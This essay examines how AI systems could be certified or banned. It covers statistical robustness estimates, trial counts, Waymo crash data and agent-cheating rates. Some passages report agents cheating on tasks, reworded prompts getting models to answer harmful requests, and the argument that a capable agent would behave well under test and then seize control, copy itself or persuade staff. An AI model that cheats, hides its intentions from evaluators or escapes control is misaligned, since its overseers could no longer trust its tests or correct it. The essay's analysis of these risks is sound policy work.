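1. Make hundreds or thousands of randomly altered copies of the input, all within the permitted range.
2. Run each copy through the network and record the highest confidence score that any *wrong* label gets.
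3. Check whether these scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If they don't, apply a Box-Cox transformation, which stretches or compresses the scale, and check again. If the scores still fail the check, stop without a result.
4. Use the mean and standard deviation to calculate how much of the curve lies beyond the confidence threshold at which a wrong answer counts as a failure.

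Levy and Katz work through an example with 10,000 altered copies of one picture. The highest score for a wrong answer averaged 0.499 across the copies, with a standard deviation of 0.059. They set the threshold at 0.6, about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean. About 96% of a normal curve lies below that point, so the picture's robustness score is about 96%.

This sounds good until one looks at the threshold. By the same curve, nearly half of the copies gave a wrong label more than 50% confidence, which means that the network mislabelled them. Most of these errors don't count, because their confidence was below 60%. Levy and Katz justify this by expecting a safety-critical system to warn its operator when confidence is low. A ranker that silently drops an applicant to 70th place gives no such warning, so an authority would have to count every wrong answer. (Levy and Perl use the letter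 δ both for this threshold and for the acceptable failure rate, which makes the two easy to confuse.)

A certificate has to cover more than one picture or one CV, so gRoMA, the "global" version of RoMA, runs RoMA on a sample of inputs from one category and averages the scores. It then uses Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, to bound how far the average is likely to be from the true value. Separate categories matter because Levy and Katz found that random disturbance was more than four times as likely to cause a confident error on pictures of cats as on pictures of trucks. They suggest that a user might demand a higher score for stop signs than for parking signs.

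gRoMA only runs on inputs that the network already classifies correctly. It therefore measures how stable the right answers are, which is different from how often the answers are right. Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023), in *gRoMA*, reported category scores between 99.52% and 99.91% for a network that got 6.3% of its ordinary test pictures wrong.

Both methods work without access to a network's internals, which would make them convenient for outside auditors. But they need the network's confidence scores, and a vendor may show customers only the final ranking.

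Levy and Perl illustrate the procedure with an automatic emergency brake. They borrow a target from aviation, no more than one failure in a billion operating hours, and divide the allowed failures among glare, a scratched lens and electronic noise according to how often each occurs. For instance, if glare is present 1% of the time and is allotted a third of the failures, the brake would be allowed about 3.3 failures per 100 million hours of glare. The example shows how a regulator could set out the calculation. Levy and Perl did not test an actual brake, and they say a full validation would need a real deployed system.

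RoMA gives a failure probability per image, but the target is per hour, so the estimate has to be converted. A camera that takes 30 images a second produces 108,000 an hour. If one misread image were enough to cause a failure, the network could misread only about one image in 10¹⁴. If the brake combines many images before it acts, the permitted rate is much higher, but an engineer then has to show how errors in successive images are related, since a problem such as a scratch on the lens affects all of them.

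### How the estimates compare with exact counts

For very small networks, an algorithm called Exact Count can find the true failure rate by dividing the whole range of inputs into safe and unsafe regions. Levy and Perl report that RoMA's estimates differed from exact results by less than 1% on networks small enough for Exact Count, such as the 300-neuron networks of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft.

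The original experiment, in *Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025), supports a narrower claim. RoMA's estimates were within one percentage point of the exact counts for six small synthetic networks. On all five ACAS Xu networks, the exact count timed out after 24 hours, so RoMA's estimates could not be checked against it.

The six networks were also far worse than anything a company would sell, with true failure rates from 10.6% to 95%. RoMA's estimate for the best of them was close, at 9.6%, but four of the six estimates, including this one, were too low. An error of one percentage point is also ten million times as large as a target failure rate of one in a billion. The comparison shows that RoMA can tell a network that fails a tenth of the time from one that fails half the time, but it does not test the method's accuracy at very low failure rates.

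Another problem is that RoMA relies on normally distributed scores. In Levy and Katz's picture experiments, fewer than 13% of the images produced normal scores before the transformation. With the transformation, RoMA still gave no answer for 18% of queries in one experiment and about 10% in another. If the network behaves most erratically on those inputs, leaving them out makes the system look less fragile than it is.

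Fragility is harder to measure in systems that process text. Levy, Ashrov and Katz tested two language models that sort film reviews into positive and negative. When they swapped words for similar ones, the scores were normally distributed for 82% of sentences with one model and 75% with the other. When they introduced typing errors, the scores failed the normality check even after the transformation. The estimates of 94.44% and 93.94% were still very close to the exact figures of 94.61% and 93.84%, which the team could calculate because a sentence has a limited number of one-letter typos.

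Levy and Perl accept that without normality, even a good estimate has no formal guarantee. One of their remedies is to change the kind of disturbance tested until normality holds, for instance from typos to word substitutions. The certificate is then valid, but it doesn't cover the typos that applicants will still make.

### How many trials a target takes

The simplest way to bound a failure rate needs no bell curve. Testers run n independent trials and count the failures. If the true failure rate were δ, the chance of seeing none would be (1 − δ)ⁿ. To claim with confidence 1 − α that the rate is no higher than δ, the testers need this chance to be at most α. For small δ, that gives

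n = ln(1/α) / δ

At 99% confidence, α is 0.01 and ln(1/α) is about 4.6, so showing that the failure rate is at most one in a billion takes about 4.6 billion trials without a failure.

Hoeffding's inequality, which Levy and Perl use, is far more demanding. It limits how far an average of values between 0 and 1 can stray from the truth, whatever their distribution. For a margin of t, the number of trials is

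n = ln(1/α) / (2t²)

A margin larger than the target would be useless, so t can be at most 10⁻⁹, and n comes to about 2.3 × 10¹⁸.

| Target failure rate | Failure-free trials, 95% confidence | Failure-free trials, 99% confidence | Hoeffding trials, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 460 | 23,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 | 230 million |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.6 million | 2.3 × 10¹² |
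| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 4.6 billion | 2.3 × 10¹⁸ |

A computer that ran a million trials a second would finish 4.6 billion trials in about 77 minutes, but would need about 73,000 years for the number required by Hoeffding's inequality. The gap is so large because the inequality has to hold for a failure rate of 50% as well as for one near zero, so it doesn't take into account that averages vary less when failures are rare. For a target of one failure in a billion, the bound would keep every system off the market. Levy and Perl acknowledge that it is conservative and could exclude safe systems.

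The gRoMA experiment shows how researchers manage with fewer samples. It used a hundred pictures per category and a margin of five percentage points. If the scores could fall anywhere between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality would guarantee only that the chance of the average overstating the truth by more than that margin was at most 61%. Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz reported a chance below 0.16% for every category because they assumed that the scores stay within five standard deviations of their mean. This assumption is plausible for their data, but it concerns scores that nobody has observed.

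RoMA similarly extrapolates beyond its data. On a normal curve, a probability of one in a billion corresponds to a point about six standard deviations above the mean, but a sample of 1,000 copies will usually reach only a little beyond three. Past that point, the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the curve, which a goodness-of-fit test can check only where there are data.

Suppose one disturbance in a million triggers a fault in the brake's camera. A sample of 1,000 disturbances has a 0.1% chance of including one that does. In the other 99.9% of cases, the scores look normal, and the certificate could give a failure rate of one in a billion when the true rate is one in a million. Levy and Perl acknowledge that sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness and "falsely" certify an unsafe system.

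Counting failures directly avoids that leap but still requires assuming that the trials resemble real use, that they are independent, and that the system does not change between the test and the sale. Four billion simulated sunsets may be easy to run, but they will all contain the same error if the simulator draws glare wrongly.

The ranker is much easier to test. At a failure rate of 1%, about 20 of the 2,000 applicants would be treated wrongly. An authority that accepted this rate could check it with 460 failure-free trials, or about 660 if it allowed one failure. A vendor could run these trials in an afternoon, provided that somebody can define a failure. Testers can check whether a typo moves a CV out of the top 50 without knowing who deserves the job, but a ranker that always puts older applicants last would easily pass this test.

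### The RAND and Waymo mileages

The best-known calculation of this kind for driverless cars is in Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, published by the American research institute RAND in 2016. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher, driverless cars would have to travel ln(20) / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) miles, or about 275 million, without killing anyone. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

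Ten years later, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has covered almost exactly that distance. In November 2026, Fortune reported on a Waymo analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, up to the end of June. According to Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, the cars were in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) gives the company's figure for the reduction as 82%.

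RAND's test requires 275 million miles without a death, and one death would raise the requirement to about 435 million. Waymo's 82% reduction is in crashes that injured someone, so it doesn't show that Waymo has passed the test. If 841 fewer of these crashes is an 82% reduction, human drivers would have had about 1,026 and Waymo's cars had about 185.

For that purpose, 271 million miles is ample. Injuries are much more common than deaths, and Kalra and Paddock thought a few million failure-free miles could be enough to bound their rate. They calculated that estimating any rate to within 20% requires observing about 96 events. Waymo's 185 give a margin of roughly 14%, so random variation in that count would leave the reduction somewhere between 79% and 85%. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious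 Crashes* (2026) reports a larger reduction for serious crashes, but this does not bound the death rate.

The choice of human drivers for the comparison adds uncertainty beyond random variation. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body that is funded by insurers and does not sell robotaxi rides, published a study in July 2026. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that the study found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles. The 68% and 82% figures cover different crashes and distances, so they don't estimate the same quantity, but both show fewer crashes for Waymo.

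Both figures are averages over the places where the cars drove. RAND's benchmark covered all American roads and all weather, while Waymo chooses its cities. Results vary even among those cities, and Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) singles out Austin as the exception. A good average can also hide a rare situation that the cars handle badly, such as the freeway construction closure that several of them entered before California barred them from freeways in November. When a fleet gets new software, the miles it drove on older versions are weaker evidence about the current one.

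Regulators also face a timing problem, because Waymo collected most of this evidence by carrying passengers on public roads after it had permission to do so. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) warned that it might be impossible to measure safety accurately until a great many of the vehicles were on the road. If an authority had required 275 million miles of driving before release, a test fleet would never have completed them.

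### Benchmarks and the wording of a question

Developers usually measure the safety of language models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a scoring rule. Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, argue that regulation based on benchmarks gives false assurance. They contrast benchmarks with car crash tests. A car that survives a crash at 100 km/h should survive one at 60, because physics explains how speed affects the result. Nobody has a theory of that kind for language models, so a model that refuses to answer a dangerous question may still answer it when someone rewords it.

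To test how much wording and formatting affect safety, researchers took 160 harmful requests from an existing safety benchmark and put each into 20 differently worded or formatted instructions. The requests kept their meaning, and some changes were as small as replacing lower case with capitals. Another model judged the 35,200 answers from 11 models. For most models, the safety score differed by at least five percentage points between the best and worst wording, and for Mixtral 8x7B by about 20. In some cases, a model refused a request for help with smuggling drugs in one format and answered it in another.

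Levy and Perl cite this as evidence about "leading" models, but the models had only 7 to 70 billion parameters, and the strongest systems of 2026 may be steadier. Some of the variation was also noise. When Stanovsky and colleagues compared wordings in pairs, the median model showed a statistically significant difference in 24% of pairs, compared with about 5% expected by chance. The effect is real, but a typical change of wording made no detectable difference.

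The experiment also suggests a partial remedy. If wording changes the score, an authority can require tests with many wordings and look at the worst result. This addresses the sensitivity that Stanovsky and colleagues found, but not others that nobody has thought to test. The researchers would go further and replace reliance on benchmarks with human oversight and audits of real outputs for high-risk uses, and clear warnings for the rest. One of them, Gadi Perl, also wrote the certification proposal with Levy. That proposal relies on a test before release, although the paper with Stanovsky says that no such test can guarantee safe behaviour without a breakthrough in understanding models. The two positions are compatible only because the certificate covers a stated range of random disturbances, a limit that an official could overlook by reading "certified" as "safe".

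### Measured misbehaviour in AI agents

AI agents can fail by breaking the rules of the task, even without any disturbance. In December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public record of how often agents cheat across 25 test scenarios.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
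| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The highest rate is almost 80 times the lowest, and two models from the same company have very different rates. Differences this large are useful to a buyer and are unlikely to be due to sampling error. But 25 scenarios are a small sample of what agents do. A rate of 4% could mean that a model cheats once in every 25 runs whatever the task, or that it cheats every time in one scenario and never in the others. A deployer could avoid the one bad task, but not occasional cheating that might happen on any task.

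The measured rate of cheating also depends on how cheating is defined. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts an agent as cheating when it goes outside the scope of the task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. AISI used another language model to look for cheating in the agents' reasoning and actions, and it treats its rates as lower bounds because that monitor can miss cases. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026) reports that each of the five frontier models in the July study attempted to cheat at least once in its 475 runs. Even if a model had never cheated in 475 runs, testers could conclude with 99% confidence only that it cheats in less than about 1% of runs. An agent that carries out 10,000 tasks a day could stay within that bound and still cheat almost a hundred times a day.

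### Failure rates and integrity levels

Some industries already sort systems by numerical targets. In aviation, engineers following the guideline ARP 4754 rate each function of an aircraft by what would happen if it failed. The target for flight control is one failure in a billion hours. The industrial safety standard IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels. The table shows its limits for functions in continuous use and how much failure-free testing each would require under the formula above.

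| Integrity level | Dangerous failures per hour, at most | Failure-free hours, 99% confidence | The same for one machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 460,000 | 53 years |
| 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 4.6 million | 530 years |
| 3 | 10⁻⁷ | 46 million | 5,300 years |
| 4 | 10⁻⁸ | 460 million | 53,000 years |

Engineers set a system's integrity level by the harm that a failure would cause, then collect evidence that the system meets that level. Legal tiers for AI systems should still depend on use and consequences, rather than on how often the systems fail. If a low failure rate put a brake in the bottom tier, its maker would escape the tests that showed the low rate. A bound on the failure rate could instead be the condition for selling a system in a given tier.

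That would work for the lower levels of risk. The table shows that testing alone is not feasible for the higher ones, and aviation doesn't rely on it. The aviation software standard, DO-178, requires developers to trace every requirement through the design and the code to the tests. Inspectors can follow these links because people wrote the code to do specific things. A neural network has no such links, so an authority that required the top integrity level would have little to inspect in place of the missing test hours.

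Levy and Perl write, citing a source from 2011, that no commercial aircraft has crashed because of a failure in software certified under DO-178. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed after flight-control software acted on a faulty sensor reading and repeatedly pushed the nose down. The software did what its specification required, so the claim may be technically true, but a low failure rate doesn't make a system safe if failure is measured against a bad specification.

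Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, also say that testing is not enough. They would treat the AI part as untrusted and put an independent check around it. Suppose a vision network and a separate radar check each miss one pedestrian in 1,000. If their failures are independent, both miss the same pedestrian once in a million encounters. Testers can bound each rate separately with about 4,600 failure-free trials if the true rates are well below that, instead of running 4.6 million trials on the whole system. But if the radar misses a tenth of the pedestrians that the camera misses, perhaps because heavy rain affects both, the combined rate is one in 10,000. Only trials in which the camera fails would reveal this, and those are rare.

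The method also needs a system with a definite job. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a specific purpose lets engineers identify the possible harms and work out how dependable the system has to be. A brake has such a purpose, and so does the ranker. A general-purpose agent may both book flights and change a hospital's database, and a cheating rate of 0.8% might be tolerable for booking flights but alarming for changing the database. An authority could set a maximum rate for each job, but no single maximum for the model would suit both.

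## Reasons for banning a whole class of system, and the replies

Some critics want lawmakers to ban a whole kind of AI system, including products that nobody has tested yet, because they have objections that a maximum failure rate would not address. They give four main reasons: the use may wrong people even when the system works, the system may be unable to do what its seller claims, there may be no test that could show it is safe, and the uses that a law permits may spread until nobody can reverse them. Campaigners often combine these reasons, but each needs different evidence, and a lawmaker can accept one without accepting the rest.

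### Uses that wrong people even when the system works

Most AI laws try to reduce the harm a system does while keeping its benefits. Kaminski (2023), in *The Developing Law of AI*, calls this risk regulation and argues that governments that start by measuring and reducing a system's risks have already decided that people will use it. They then tend to work on the harms they can measure. An agency can count a facial recognition system's wrong matches but can't measure what constant surveillance does to public life, so it will probably ask for fewer wrong matches. Kaminski borrows the term "techno-correctionism" from the legal scholar Jessica Eaglin for this habit of improving a technology without asking whether anyone should use it.

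If a city's cameras scan 100,000 commuters a day and wrongly match one in 1,000 with a police watch list, they produce 100 false alarms a day. Perfect software would end the false alarms, but it would also let the police follow any commuter to a clinic or a political meeting without losing them. Someone who objects to the tracking would therefore consider a more accurate system worse.

The philosopher Evan Selinger and the law professor Woodrow Hartzog argue in *The Inconsentability of Facial Surveillance* that asking people's permission would not solve the problems of facial surveillance. People in public rely on obscurity, meaning that strangers rarely know who they are and seldom try to find out. Someone who agrees to a face scan in a shop can't foresee how much obscurity she is giving up, and if enough people agree, those who refused lose theirs too.

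One can test this ground by asking whether the objection would still hold if the system made no mistakes. The objection to software that ranks job applicants mostly wouldn't. A recruiter who skims 2,000 CVs gives each one a few seconds, so it is hard to see how an accurate ranker would wrong the applicants by comparison. But the objection to the feature that reads anxiety from a video interview would still hold, because applicants have good reasons to hide their nerves and accurate software would take that choice away from them.

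The usual reply is that safeguards and narrow exceptions can protect the same rights. Governments tap telephones, which is at least as intrusive as scanning faces, and many countries require a judge's permission for this instead of banning it. The EU AI Act similarly allows the police to use live facial recognition only for a short list of purposes and with prior authorisation. A complete ban would stop the police from using it to look for a missing child. Alessandro Mantelero, whose book Kaminski cites as the opposing view, argues that risk regulation can and should protect human rights.

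The comparison with telephones is imperfect, because a wiretap targets the people named in the warrant, whereas a system looking for one missing child has to scan everyone who walks past. The exception therefore has a narrow purpose but affects many people. A law could require the police to delete, within a second, every face that doesn't match. That would satisfy people who worry mainly about a permanent record of everyone's movements, but not those who think the scanning itself changes how people behave, since a passer-by can't see whether the police have deleted anything. Evidence about the system's accuracy won't settle the two sides' disagreement about which of these is the harm.

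The reply also depends on somebody checking the safeguards. Kaminski called it strange that the draft AI Act required an outside body to assess products that threaten physical safety, but let most providers certify their own systems when the main threat was to fundamental rights. The final Act keeps this split for most systems on the Annex III list, including the ranker. So in Europe, providers themselves will certify many of the safeguards that are supposed to make a ban unnecessary.

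### Systems that cannot do what they claim

A ban may also be justified because a product is worthless. Sharma (2024), in *To Be, Or Not To Be?*, uses the term "Impossible AI" for systems that supposedly perform tasks no system could ever perform. Examples include software meant to detect criminality or sexuality from a face, or to predict crime. The Israeli company Faception has said it can tell from a photograph whether someone is a terrorist.

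Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, distinguish two kinds of impossible task. A task is conceptually impossible if there is no plausible link between the data and the thing predicted, as when software tries to predict criminality from faces. It is practically impossible if the link may exist but nobody has the data needed. Their example of practical impossibility is predictive policing. Software that forecasts burglaries needs data on where burglaries happen, but police records show where victims reported them and where officers were looking.

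This distinction affects how long a ban should last. Better data could make a practically impossible task possible, but it won't help if the task makes no sense. Raji and colleagues also accept that a task can be impossible for one group of developers and not for another. A ban based on practical impossibility should therefore come with a review date.

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, make a broader argument that covers the ranker. They define predictive optimization as using machine learning to predict someone's future and then making a decision about that person on the basis of the prediction. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 applications, and examined eight closely. They found seven recurring flaws that better engineering can't easily fix. One is that developers often train a system on something that is easy to record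 instead of on what the user cares about:

| System | What it is supposed to predict | What its data record |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (bail decisions) | Risk before trial | Re-arrest within two years, or failure to appear in court |
| Allegheny Family Screening Tool | Mistreatment of a child | Placement in foster care, or several referrals within two years |
| ImpactPro (health programmes) | Medical need | Cost of healthcare |
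| HireVue (recruitment) | Performance in a job | Job success after joining a firm |

ImpactPro was trained to predict the cost of patients' care. People with poor access to doctors cost less to treat, so the software would rate them as healthier than they are even if it predicted cost perfectly.

Another flaw is that the people a system is used on may differ from those in its training data. Developers built the Public Safety Assessment, which American courts use before trial, on 1.5 million cases from 300 jurisdictions. In some places that adopted it, violent reoffending was less than a tenth as common as in those data, so the courts detained too many people. Wang and colleagues conclude that every application of predictive optimization is illegitimate unless its developer justifies how it avoids the seven flaws. This is stricter than most current law, but in the terms used here it is closer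 to conditional approval than to a ban, because a vendor that could provide the justification would be free to sell.

The case for a ban on this ground depends on whether any version of the product could work. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) proposes questions about whether the predictive task is legitimate and the data suitable. One bad result is not enough to answer them, because it may only mean that one company built its product badly.

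Opponents of a ban reply that a performance test would also remove worthless systems. An authority would ask the vendor to show that the software works as advertised, which a fraudulent product would fail to do, and it wouldn't need to settle the psychology of emotion first. Raji and colleagues point out that existing law partly serves this purpose. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against misleading claims about a product without proving that the seller meant to deceive. In 2024 it acted against Evolv, a maker of AI weapon scanners for schools, over claims about what its scanners could detect.

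Proving that something is impossible is also hard. Sharma does not argue that all Impossible AI should be illegal, and reports that many researchers regard the evidence against emotion recognition as "a hurdle, not a wall". The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, recommended banning such software in federal law enforcement but not elsewhere, because it might still be useful. Requiring the software to pass a test, instead of banning it, would leave that possibility open.

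But a performance test needs correct answers to compare the results with, and these are often missing. An employer with 2,000 applicants for one job learns only how well the person it hires does the work, so neither the vendor of the ranking software nor its critics can show whether the software chose the best candidate. Developers of emotion-reading software have a similar problem. If they test a product against photographs that people have labelled "angry" or "sad", it can score 95% by reproducing the labellers' guesses, even if those guesses are wrong.

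Raji and colleagues describe a British case in which the testing company ETS used voice recognition to look for people who had paid someone else to sit their English exam. ETS classed 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid and another 39% as questionable. The government began cancelling visas without the expertise to check the results. Experts later disagreed about the error rate, with estimates ranging from 1% to 30%. If those rates apply to the "invalid" tests, between about 340 and 10,200 accusations were false.

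Test results from before release can also be misleading. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and claimed it scored between 0.76 and 0.83. The score is the chance that the tool gives a patient who develops sepsis a higher risk rating than one who doesn't, so random guessing would score 0.5. Hundreds of hospitals had used the tool by the time an outside study found a score of 0.63. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) raises the same concern about general-purpose AI, whose faults may appear only in real use.

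Testing products one at a time also lets some worthless ones through by luck. Suppose 100 vendors submit software that does no better than chance, and the authority's test has a 5% probability of passing each product. About five will pass. A vendor that can make small changes and try again, with the same odds each time, will more likely than not pass within 14 attempts. If the task itself makes no sense, banning the whole class avoids this problem and saves the cost of the tests.

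Testing also helps only if somebody acts on the result. Raji and colleagues note that New York's transport authority continued its facial recognition programme after a trial with a reported error rate of 100%.

So the reply works best when the correct answer is easy to check, as with a weapon scanner, and worst when nobody can say what the correct answer is. Kaminski would ban "snake-oil" systems at least where they significantly affect people, and gives the example of hiring software that claims to read an applicant's feelings or personality. She also suggests that a strict accuracy requirement could ban some systems in practice.

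The EU's ban on emotion recognition combines this reason with another. According to Sharma, the first draft of the AI Act only required companies to tell people about the software, until campaigners argued that this would legitimise a practice with little scientific basis. They disputed the assumption that everyone's face shows the same feelings in the same way, an assumption psychologists have repeatedly rejected. The preamble to the final Act cites both the weak science and the imbalance of power in workplaces and schools. But the ban exempts medical and safety uses. The weak science alone would not justify this exemption, because software that cannot tell whether a pupil is frightened presumably cannot tell whether a patient is.

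Sharma warns campaigners against "criti-hype", criticism that accepts a seller's boasts to make a product sound more frightening. A US senator worried that governments could use emotion recognition to pick dissidents out of a crowd with great accuracy. Lawmakers who believed this might ban the software at protests but leave it in job interviews, where the damage it does is more ordinary. A critic can still argue that the software does not work today and that it would be more intrusive if it ever did, provided that she keeps the two claims separate.

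### Systems that no test could show to be safe

Raji and colleagues wrote in 2022 that it was "extremely premature" to worry about losing control of an intelligent agent, given how many AI products did not work at all. That was a reasonable description of the products they studied, but it is a much weaker argument in 2026, when AI agents carry out long tasks with little supervision. Some researchers argue for banning such agents because they may work too well for anyone to test.

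Korzekwa (2023), in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, describes common proposals that copy the rules for ordinary products. Under these proposals, a company builds a system, tests it, and either releases it or sends it back for more work. Korzekwa thinks this fails for advanced AI because a system's behaviour in a test does not reliably predict its behaviour afterwards, and because the system can do harm before the test is over.

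One of his examples comes from a simulation of evolution by the researcher Charles Ofria, who wanted to stop his digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. After each mutation, he paused the program, measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Speeds stayed level for a while and then rose again, because the organisms had evolved to recognise the test and stop copying themselves during it. They were tiny programs with no plans or understanding, but the test had selected the ones that passed it and behaved differently elsewhere.

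In a 2024 article in Science, *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell make the argument for agents that plan over long periods far better than people can. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Developers train an agent to get as much reward as possible, and people keep the power to withhold the reward.
2. A sufficiently capable agent could get more reward by taking that power away from them.
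3. An agent that plans ahead will not try this while people can still shut it down, so it behaves well in tests.
4. A test that gave it a real chance to take control would be dangerous, and a test that didn't would reveal little.

They conclude that governments should not allow developers to build such agents, and should tightly control the resources needed to build them.

To see how much the third step matters, suppose there is a 10% chance that a new agent is dangerous, and that safe agents always pass the test. If a dangerous agent would pass only 5% of the time, a pass lowers the chance of danger to about 0.6%. If it would pass half the time, the chance falls to about 5%. If it would always pass, the chance stays at 10%, however many times the developer repeats the test. Using failure-free trials to bound the failure rate cannot help here, because that method works only if the system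 behaves in trials as it does in use.

This reason for a ban therefore applies only if a dangerous agent could pass a test about as often as a safe one. That is not yet true of every system on the market. Britain's AI Security Institute caught all five models in its July 2026 study trying to cheat, which shows that tests still detect some misbehaviour, though not how much they miss.

Korzekwa's second point, which does not depend on deception, is that an agent could copy itself or persuade an employee to help it while still under development, when it may already have internet access. Approval before sale would come too late to prevent this. He adds caveats, including that rules modelled on product safety may still be useful alongside others, and he doesn't propose a ban.

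The best-known call for such a ban is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms all humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, signed it. The prohibition would last until there was strong public support for lifting it and broad scientific consensus that developers could proceed safely and controllably.

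Critics first ask what a ban would forbid. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, a 2025 essay, objects to proposals to ban any AI that could lead to human extinction, because a company could always deny that its system was covered and conclusive proof would come too late. The lawyer supports a ban, but wants it to name measurable warning signs, such as a system's ability to copy itself or to acquire resources on a large scale. The proposal is modeled on nuclear arms control, which uses thresholds such as 8 kg of plutonium or a missile that can carry 500 kg for 300 km.

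Those figures are less helpful than the essay suggests. Nuclear inspectors use the 8 kg figure to decide how much missing material they must be able to detect, and the missile figures come from voluntary guidelines on exports. No treaty bans countries from exceeding either limit. Abilities are also harder to measure reliably than the weight of plutonium, because a dangerous agent that can hide its intentions in a test might also hide its abilities. A ban defined by measured abilities therefore has the same weakness as approval based on tests. Cohen and colleagues would avoid this by controlling the resources that go into an agent. But computing power is a crude measure of danger, and the lawyer expects companies to design their systems to get around any limit on it.

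Verifying a ban is a separate problem. A government that stopped its own laboratories from building a banned system would want to know that other countries had done the same. Inspectors can find a large data centre, but they would have more trouble telling whether it was training a banned agent or a permitted model.

Opponents also point to the benefits a ban would give up. The ability to plan for months, which makes an agent dangerous, would also let it run a medical research programme, so a ban would remove the benefit along with the danger. A ban could also be hard to end. The Statement makes lifting it depend on a scientific consensus, and scientists may struggle to reach one about a kind of system that nobody is allowed to build. Research on weaker systems would provide some of the evidence, though perhaps not about the abilities that worry people most.

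Another reply is that developers do not have to trust the agent. Engineers already put independent checks around components they can't verify, as Bloomfield and Rushby recommend. Developers could limit an agent's permissions and monitor it with separate software. This makes sense as long as the checks are better at detecting trouble than the agent is at hiding it. Cohen and colleagues are concerned with agents for which that would no longer be true, so the two sides disagree partly about when such agents will arrive.

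### Permitted uses that spread

A harmless use may lead to harmful ones. In a 2018 essay, Hartzog and Selinger called for a ban on facial recognition before it became too entrenched to remove. The cameras and photo databases already exist, so a police force allowed to look for murderers can look for shoplifters by changing its watchlist. Each extension looks like a small step from the last, and by the time people object, the police and their suppliers depend on the system.

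This argument supports a ban only if the permitted use makes the next one much cheaper or more acceptable, ordinary legal limits are too weak to stop the spread, and the spread would be very difficult to reverse.

There is good evidence that users ignore limits. In one year, police in Las Vegas used unsuitable pictures in almost half of their facial recognition searches. Raji and colleagues report this case and also mention police departments that uploaded sketches and photographs of celebrities. Amazon told critics that police should set its Rekognition software to report only matches with at least 95% or 99% confidence, but at least one police customer said it did not know it had to change the default setting. These examples show officers using a permitted tool badly, which is slightly different from using it for new purposes. Kaminski mentions use for new purposes too, but gives no case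 that traces one use growing into another.

The claim that a system can't be withdrawn once it is in use is weaker. Police in Los Angeles, New York and Chicago have shelved predictive policing systems, according to Sharma. In 2022, a judge ruled that Buenos Aires's facial recognition system for finding fugitives was unconstitutional. Oregon dropped a tool for deciding which families social workers should investigate, after critics published evidence of racial bias in a similar tool. Bans can be reversed too. Virginia largely stopped its local police from using facial recognition in 2021, then allowed it again in 2022 on conditions that included a minimum accuracy score.

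However, most of the systems that governments abandoned were inaccurate, biased or ineffective. A system that works well would have more defenders, so these cases are weaker evidence of whether a city would give up accurate facial recognition. Withdrawing a system also does not undo the harm it did. Wang and colleagues describe a Dutch algorithm, introduced in 2013, that wrongly accused 30,000 parents of welfare fraud and left many of them with enormous debts. The government resigned over it only after the damage had gone on for years.

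The clearest irreversible step is a technical one, publishing a model's parameters, because anyone can keep a copy and no regulator can recall them all. That supports a strict rule about publication, but gives little reason to ban a model that the company runs on its own computers and can switch off. For most other systems, the evidence better supports limiting what they may be used for and setting an expiry date on the permission than banning them.

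### The call for red lines

People who want international bans often call them "red lines". Randolph and Rotenberg (2024) argue in *The AI Red Line Challenge* that such limits are not new. Both work for the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which campaigns for bans. They cite American regulators' bans on lawn darts, a garden game with heavy metal points, in 1988 after a few deaths, and later on powdered medical gloves. These examples show that an authority doesn't have to wait for a disaster. But lawn darts were easy for families to do without and for officials to recognise, unlike many AI systems.

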